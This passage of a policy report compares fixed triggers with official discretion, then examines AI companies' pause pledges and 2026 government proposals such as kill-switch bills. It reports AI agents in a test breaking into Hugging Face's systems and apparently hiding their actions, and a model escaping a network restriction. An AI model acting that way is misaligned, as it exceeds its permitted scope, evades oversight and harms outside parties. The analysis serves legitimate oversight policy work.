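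An announced trigger may also make an opponent hurry. On 29 July Germany warned Russia that further preparations would force Germany to mobilise. Bethmann meant to restrain the Russians, but Sazonov took the warning as a sign that war was coming, which strengthened his case for general mobilisation. Such a trigger deters only if the other side believes that holding back will keep it safe.

Linked triggers also spread mistakes. Suppose five governments each have an independent 2% chance of mobilising in error during a crisis, and each will mobilise if any other does. One mistake is then enough to set off all five, so each government's chance of mobilising because of an error rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%.

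The cost of a false alarm is different too. When Taiwan opened a command centre for an outbreak that stayed small, it lost some staff time. A mistaken strike on another nuclear power may be impossible to undo. Suppose that immediate retaliation is worth 1 if the enemy's leader ordered the attack, because it discourages another, and costs 50 if he did not, because it may start a war that he was trying to avoid. If d is the probability that he ordered it, retaliation is worthwhile only if

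d > 50(1 − d),

which requires d to be above 98%. The figures are invented, but nobody in Washington on 27 October could have been nearly that sure.

Deterrence is still the best argument for an automatic response. Once an attack has happened, retaliation may only make matters worse, so an opponent has reason to doubt that a sensible leader will carry it out, which is the time-inconsistency problem again. A leader who could not back down would make a more convincing threat. If the threat works, the trigger is never used, so a long period without use may be a sign of success.

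### The case for an override

Kennedy could suspend the plan with little political damage because it was secret. Breaking a public promise to bomb the site would have hurt him more and might have led Khrushchev to doubt his other threats. But secrecy also removed most of the plan's value as a deterrent, because the officers who fired at the U-2 could not have feared a specific response they had never heard of.

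An override lets leaders use information that the planners did not have. On 23 October the ExComm could not know that by the time a plane was lost, Khrushchev would have made two offers to settle the crisis, or that the military chiefs themselves would oppose hitting a single site. Taylor ignored this when he appealed to consistency. Advisers raised the question again in November. *Memorandum for members of the NSC Executive Committee from Brubeck, November 19* discussed how Cuba and the Soviet Union would react to a limited strike on a SAM site. By then it seemed that the two governments might disagree about whether to fire on American planes at all, which mattered a great deal in choosing a target.

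The right to stop a planned response is of little use without an alternative. The tsar cancelled general mobilisation on 29 July, but his generals had no workable plan for a partial one, and he gave in to them the next day. The Kaiser had the authority to turn his army round but no timetable for doing so. Kennedy, by contrast, could continue low-level flights, keep the blockade in place and offer a trade. A government that wants to be able to override a planned response therefore has to prepare an alternative in advance and keep it up to date.

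An override makes most sense when an opponent may respond to the prepared action. In an epidemic, where leaders tend to act late, it could bring back the delay that the trigger was supposed to prevent.

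## AI companies' if-then commitments, 2023 to 2026

AI companies' if-then commitments have the same weakness as the plan that Kennedy set aside in October 1962, which bound nobody outside his own government. The company that makes the pledge also runs the tests, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and can rewrite the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had made two of the best-known pledges. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work on a model that had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability.

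### Karnofsky's tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on if-then commitments with METR in 2023, explained them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer names a *tripwire capability* and the safeguards it must have in place if a model has that capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model.

His main example is advice on making chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

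The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. This is difficult because users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding a pattern of dialogue that makes it ignore its restrictions. The developer must also store the model securely enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes it refuse such requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the first warning signs appeared.

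The ideal test would ask novices to build a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but that is out of the question. Researchers could instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but those are slow and expensive. Or they could have a human expert play the part of the model in an online chat, record where the novices need most help, and later put the same questions to a real model. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were simpler and just asked questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on such questions is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the whole project.

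Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that would make the safeguards compulsory once tests suggest the tripwire is near. The threshold formula given earlier determines how large the buffer must be. If the safeguards take eight months to build and the capability doubles every four months, work must start when the capability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. In practice the size of the buffer is a guess, because nobody knows how to measure a quarter of the ability to advise a weapon-maker.

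### Why the idea suits uncertain timing

People who expect the dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can support the same commitment. The first group expects it to bring in important safeguards, and the second expects it to require little more than regular tests. The commitment also helps companies plan, because a company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years knows what its security staff must finish by then. Anthropic said several of its teams had to hire much faster to be ready for its next level of safeguards.

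Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work poorly for harm that builds up through many small incidents. He also accepts that today's tripwires may concern the wrong dangers, but argues that some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of.

He also wanted companies to go first so that governments could learn from them. He thought regulators might be able to adopt tested versions after about two years, and warned that voluntary pledges would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The pledges are therefore a trial of a tool governments might use. They are better evidence about whether tests can detect that a tripwire has been crossed than about whether a commitment to act will hold. A government that adopted the same tripwire would need much the same tests. But a company can change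 its own policy whenever it likes and may lose business to rivals if it stops alone, whereas a law applies to every company in a country and is harder to change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures.

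The policy changed how Anthropic acted. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters that block dangerous material about weapons. It says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that it introduced them as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The buffer worked roughly as Karnofsky had intended, and Anthropic did not have to pause because the safeguards were ready.

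On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing these tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

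Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly did not happen, partly because the test results were too uncertain to be persuasive and partly because American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels alone. It cited a RAND report which said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

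Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. If Anthropic cannot make this commitment, other companies have an excuse not to make it either.

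Anthropic was open about the change, and the obstacles it describes are real. But the difficulty of later safeguards is a strange reason to drop a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for cases where the safeguards could not be achieved. Competition is a better reason, since a less careful company may take the lead if a careful one stops. Karnofsky had foreseen this and suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the system was close to building more capable models. Anthropic went further and withdrew the general promise, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels".

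This looks like time inconsistency. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when the later levels were far away, and became harder to keep as they got closer. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules slow and difficult to change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

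OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that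 level.

In April 2025, OpenAI had a trigger and an action but no plan for ending the action. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework as it stood then, made the same point about Critical capabilities. It added that the framework was a weak commitment because OpenAI was vague about how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Sixteen months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the threshold for Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It introduced stricter security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*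 (2026).

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in its *Path to Astra* (2026), after gathering more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after the designation.

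OpenAI gained 25 days by acting when it could not rule the capability out instead of waiting for the formal finding. But it did less than "halt further development" suggests, because work that met the new controls continued. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that it no longer had to halt because it specified the necessary controls the same day. The wording arguably allows both replies, which would leave managers to choose between a full and a partial halt.

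The framework also leaves other final decisions to managers. An internal group of senior staff uses test results and "holistic judgment" to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. This is closer to what this report calls guided discretion than to a trigger. OpenAI also seems to have made the designation before completing an expected update to the framework. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

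### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had also built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Astra, the OpenAI model whose delay the article covers, was not involved.

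None of the framework's thresholds covered an incident like this. OpenAI had committed only to reviewing its safeguards if it found they were not working as expected. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company went further. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume once it was safe. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

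OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of its two-week pause. On 18 August it gave both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it said it had paused after the breach to strengthen its training systems.

In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That Chinese news report covers *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November. OpenAI's document also said the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*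 (2026). OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

Anthropic slowed down too, although it no longer had a general promise to pause. In August it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks. It said it had decided this independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet.

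| Step | What led to it | Did a threshold written beforehand require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops models from running code or using internet tools in research systems, July | Hugging Face breach | No |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new controls, 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical | Yes in substance, though the written response was a halt to development |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | The breach, and on one account the Astra finding | No, managers chose it |
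| OpenAI holds back its largest training run until 28 August | The breach and the Astra finding | Unclear, since the run was for future versions of Astra |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluation for 11 days, September | A model reached the internet | No |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety criteria not yet met | Partly, because the framework requires adequate safeguards before release, but managers judge them |
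| Anthropic delays training by six weeks | Wish to strengthen safety | Anthropic cited none |

Only the pause of 7 August clearly followed from a written threshold. OpenAI's broadest pauses came after incidents had already caused visible damage, much like the guarantee of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits.

Even so, the August pause is good evidence for thresholds, because it began with test results rather than an accident involving Astra. The evidence would be stronger if the breach had not happened a few weeks before. OpenAI's managers were already worried about cyberattacks by their own models, and might otherwise have been slower to act on the same test results.

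The breach also exposed a gap in what the framework covered. For models below Critical, the strictest requirements applied mainly to release and large-scale internal use, but the harm came from a test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach, but it had not applied its monitoring to every internal test and training run. A lower threshold would not have helped much if the safeguards it triggered did not cover such tests.

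Since then OpenAI has adopted a policy much closer to a true trigger, though on a small scale. Automatic monitors check what models do during training and testing. If they report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on the task's own shutdown mechanism. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, but a mistaken pause is easy to reverse. This makes a sensitive trigger practical, as it was for the first telephone calls in the Bangladesh flood scheme.

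### Promises nobody wrote

A more radical objection to the companies' record concerns commitments they never made. Suppose that in 2020 someone had drafted a pledge to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. On this view, companies should act as if they had signed the pledge and pause at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and developers have put them in place. They should pause even if people dispute whether a particular model met the condition, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

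In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. If people in 2020 had listed the events that ought to halt AI development, many would surely have included one like this. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks.

One answer is that anyone who draws up the list today knows which conditions came true. In 2020 people might also have listed achievements that now seem harmless, such as passing a law exam, and a pledge based on those would have stopped development for little benefit. People have also learned since then which behaviour matters. A model that deceives its testers in an artificial exercise is worrying, but it differs from one that deceives and harms its users. Karnofsky himself expected that many of the 2024 tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

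The proposed pause also has no clear end. It would lift only when safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards, which may never happen, so a company that accepted this condition could be promising to stop for good. Moser and Yared's work on lockdowns supports pairing a costly measure with a stated condition for lifting it, but agreement across a research field is a poor condition because nobody can check when it has been met.

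These answers rebut the demand for an immediate halt, which rests on a pledge no company made, but they only partly address the complaint behind it. A company can say at every threshold that it has learned more since it wrote the rule. Anthropic restructured its policy before reaching its higher levels, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models reached Critical. Both had respectable reasons, but outsiders cannot easily tell a respectable reason from a convenient one when the company that wants to continue also interprets the tests and edits the rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" its safety work, Axios reported. That wording leaves the decision to the company's discretion.

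Better tests would help only partly. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. A company can therefore almost never prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and as models master the easier tests, companies will be unable to rule out such capabilities in more and more of them. If companies must halt completely whenever this happens, false alarms will become common. Anthropic took only extra precautions when it faced this situation in 2025. A company can respond that way often, but the public then has no firm evidence of danger to justify stronger measures.

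A company could at least attach a penalty to weakening a threshold that one of its models is approaching. OpenAI's framework does this in a limited way. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than its rival. As with dismissing Lohmann's central banker, the company can depart from the rule but faces a public penalty for doing so. But these conditions do not apply when OpenAI rewrites the framework.

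Competition makes such restrictions harder to accept. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. It now wants all laboratories to share common standards. In late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models had become harder to control, Exame reported. People at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a decision for the next generation as a whole.

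## What governments did about AI in 2026

In 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had a law that would automatically stop a dangerous AI model. Companies could not have rewritten such a law when it became inconvenient, the way they can rewrite their own pledges. The rules in force required companies to assess risks and report incidents, and left any further step to officials. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, American politicians proposed several emergency powers, but had enacted none by early December.

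### Rules in force before the breach

The EU's AI Act contains a true trigger, though it starts only modest action. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model enters the Act's strictest class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply without an official first deciding that the model is dangerous, but they don't require the developer to stop training or selling it.

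Computing power is an early indicator, because a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts. It is also crude, because better methods get more capability from the same computing power. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, which means it grows 2.8-fold in six months.

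The Commission can also put a model in the strict class even if it falls below the threshold, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

Enforcement is at the European Commission's discretion. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but no test result or incident obliges it to do so.

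California's law on frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026 and consists mostly of reporting duties, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the committee analysis *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The law, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, sends these reports to the Office of Emergency Services and lets the attorney general seek penalties from companies that do not comply. The duty to report is automatic, but a report does not trigger any action by the state, and the law gives the state no power to shut a model down.

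The law also sets a high threshold for what companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on extending the law to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, which suggests that it may not have covered breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

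### The shutdown of June 2026

The federal government had already found a way to get a model withdrawn without an AI law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The department was probably relying on export controls, which no government had previously enforced against access to an AI model.

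Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and said it was not creating mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The government never published its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and the two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

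The government lifted the ban after several weeks. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the ban hurt people using the models to defend computer systems and that Chinese competitors gained ground.

The June order shows that leaders can act very fast when they have discretion. Officials needed no new legislation, the order mainly hurt one company and its customers, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with that company. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the order was a false alarm, because it stated no standard that the models had failed. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. And when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company a month later, the White House did not show the same urgency.

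### From OpenAI's disclosure to December

OpenAI announced the breach on Tuesday 21 July (PYMNTS, *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*). Two days later, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would set national rules on audits, risk management and incident reports (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

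| Date | Days since disclosure | What happened | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI discloses the breach | – |
| 23 July | 2 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | No, both are bills |
| 2 August | 12 | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin, as the AI Act had long scheduled | Yes, in the EU |
| 10 September | 51 | President Trump says he has no concerns about AI causing human extinction | No |
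| 18 September | 59 | Newsom orders California's agencies to recommend new safety rules | On the agencies only |
| 29 September | 70 | Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a White House accord | No, it is voluntary |
| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | No new rules |
| 16 November | 118 | California's report proposes a shutdown power | No, the legislature must act |
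| 19 November | 121 | A sponsor outlines a revised FRONTIER Act | No |
| 4 December | 136 | Congress has still not agreed on the main elements of an AI law | No |

The only new legal powers over AI companies in the table took effect on a date that European lawmakers had set two years earlier, rather than in response to the breach. Newsom's order also relied on a fixed date. It gave the agencies until 16 November to report, and they met the deadline.

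Trump's opposition made federal action less likely. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz, quotes a former official at the federal cybersecurity agency who describes "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He says that when technology executives hear of a possible new policy, they call Trump to object, and the policy is then changed or dropped. Officials who know this have little reason to prepare anything. Because action depends on Trump's discretion, his view delays work at every level below him.

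The September accord asks the companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord did not rule out regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Like the companies' own pledges, the accord relies on them to act against their commercial interests.

The elections may matter more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some may have been thinking about electricity prices or a building site near their home, so the poll is not clear evidence that voters support emergency powers.

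Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans support restrictions, but this is a large number to win over against their own president.

On Anthropic's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, so it would slightly more than double in the 136 days from the disclosure to 4 December. The present Congress ends on 3 January. If it passed the Kill Switch Act on its last day, the rules requiring companies to maintain a means of shutdown would be due 90 days later, in early April 2027. That is 256 days after the disclosure, and on the same trend task length would have more than quadrupled by then.

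### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to build the means of shutdown and operate it when ordered to. Officials would not get a switch they could press themselves. The bill sets out who would have to comply and when.

An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer such technology to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company with an extremely capable model but few sales would therefore not be covered. The homeland security secretary would have to update these definitions every year, which might close such gaps once someone noticed them.

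**Which incidents count.** The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- an attempt to sabotage or interfere with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

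Only one of these requires any harm, so officials could in principle act early. But the last is very broad, and might cover a coding assistant that changed a minor safety setting without permission. The list excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", such as deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

The secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If the secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", he or she "may" order the company to act, but the bill does not require an order or set a deadline for the decision. It would therefore create a standing emergency power, like Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, rather than a trigger.

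The power is also worded in the past tense, so an official with excellent evidence that a model was about to escape could not use it until the model had escaped. The bill mentions "credible risk" only as something to consider when writing the rules about what companies must be technically able to do.

The action the secretary orders must be proportionate to the incident. It may include stopping the model from answering requests, cutting off some or all users, or shutting the model down. The list does not mention training, so it is unclear whether the secretary could stop a company from developing a more capable successor. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then check that it has complied, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

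A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The text sets no expiry date for an order, so it would continue until the secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies, with revenue of $500 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and stay open. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more to the largest companies.

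Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, as in California. Unless officials learned of it some other way, the emergency power could therefore stay unused for two weeks after the emergency began.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill might not have applied to the breach its promoters cite. Anadolu Agency points out that the breach happened during an evaluation, and the emergency power is generally meant for behaviour outside such tests. OpenAI said that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The company could argue that everything its agents did was part of structured testing.

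The government could reasonably reply that the model's activity on Hugging Face's systems was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. Those systems were real and outside OpenAI's control. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide whether a test ends when the model leaves the test environment.

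Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers systems offered to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. This looks like a smaller obstacle, because the bill defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing power. The requirement to sell to outsiders is in the definition of the company. OpenAI would probably have met it through its other products, and its unreleased model could then have counted too.

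It is also unclear which kind of incident the breach would have been. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). If so, it was pursuing a goal its developer had intended, although OpenAI had not intended an attack on Hugging Face. The clause on concealment may fit better, since Sanger and Volz report that the agents appeared to conspire to hide what they had done.

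Even if the bill had applied, the secretary could have chosen to do nothing. OpenAI had already stopped the models itself, so an order would mainly have added an outside check that they stayed off.

The bill fits the breach badly partly because it was written beforehand. The draft is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The date also weakens Reason's criticism that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The sponsors were at least partly following an earlier plan, though they did not revise the bill to cover the event that made it popular. On 26 November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before January.

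### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill would cover more of companies' internal work. Under section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. This power would clearly cover training and internal tests, and officials could use it before an incident occurred.

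It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" and leaves the secretary to judge how near and how likely the catastrophe must be.

The breach at Hugging Face might not have met this test either, because it was a warning of possible catastrophe, but not obviously of an imminent one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that companies would have to report losing control of a model even if it did no harm. Officials would therefore learn about such a breach but could "still only act on large events". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools to close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

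A government that can act only when disaster is imminent has no time to build safeguards that take months, so it has little choice but to order a shutdown.

Obernolte, a Republican, had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own substantive duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reports. Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, now wants to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed, and Trahan had published an outline but no new text.

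The dispute affects when governments can act as well as how strict the rules are. A uniform federal rule would spare companies from following many different laws, but while Congress debates it, California may be the only government in the country close to having a shutdown power. If a federal law displaced California's before federal powers were ready, neither government could order a shutdown in the meantime.

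### What California proposed

California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown when strong evidence shows that a catastrophe is close or that people may well lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

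This design corrects two weaknesses of the Kill Switch Act. It lets officials act on evidence of risk before an incident, and it ties the end of the order to a condition. But that condition is as much a matter of judgement as the condition for starting the order. If officials think a model might escape control again, the danger may never clearly pass.

In the Hugging Face case, evidence that agents had left their test environment would have given California good reason to see a serious risk of losing control. But CalMatters reports that the state would use its power to force a shutdown when a company refuses to contain its system. OpenAI did act, so California probably would not have used the power. That may be how it should work, since a company that knows the state can force a shutdown has more reason to arrange its own.

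The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring companies to prove that they can shut their models down. Independent auditors would test models throughout training and use. These duties would apply before any emergency and without a decision by the governor. They would probably do more than the shutdown power itself to help officials act in time, because officials can act quickly only if they know what is happening.

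The proposal on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, is less definite. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces "authority to cap" the development and use of recursive self-improvement. This is again a discretionary power rather than a trigger, since officials would have to decide when to impose a cap and how strict to make it. The power would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test of cyberattacks.

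A companion recommendation would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which could make a cap easier to apply. Officials could watch that figure rise before any damage occurred, much as the flood forecasters in Bangladesh watched the river upstream. The figure would still be easy to misread, because a company could classify the same work as ordinary research, and a more efficient system might make faster progress with less computing power.

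None of this is law. Legislators were due to return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". In the meantime the state is using an older tool, the lawsuit. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement over the attacks by its agents, but a lawsuit can only assign blame afterwards and perhaps discourage the next incident.

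### The dispute over emergency powers

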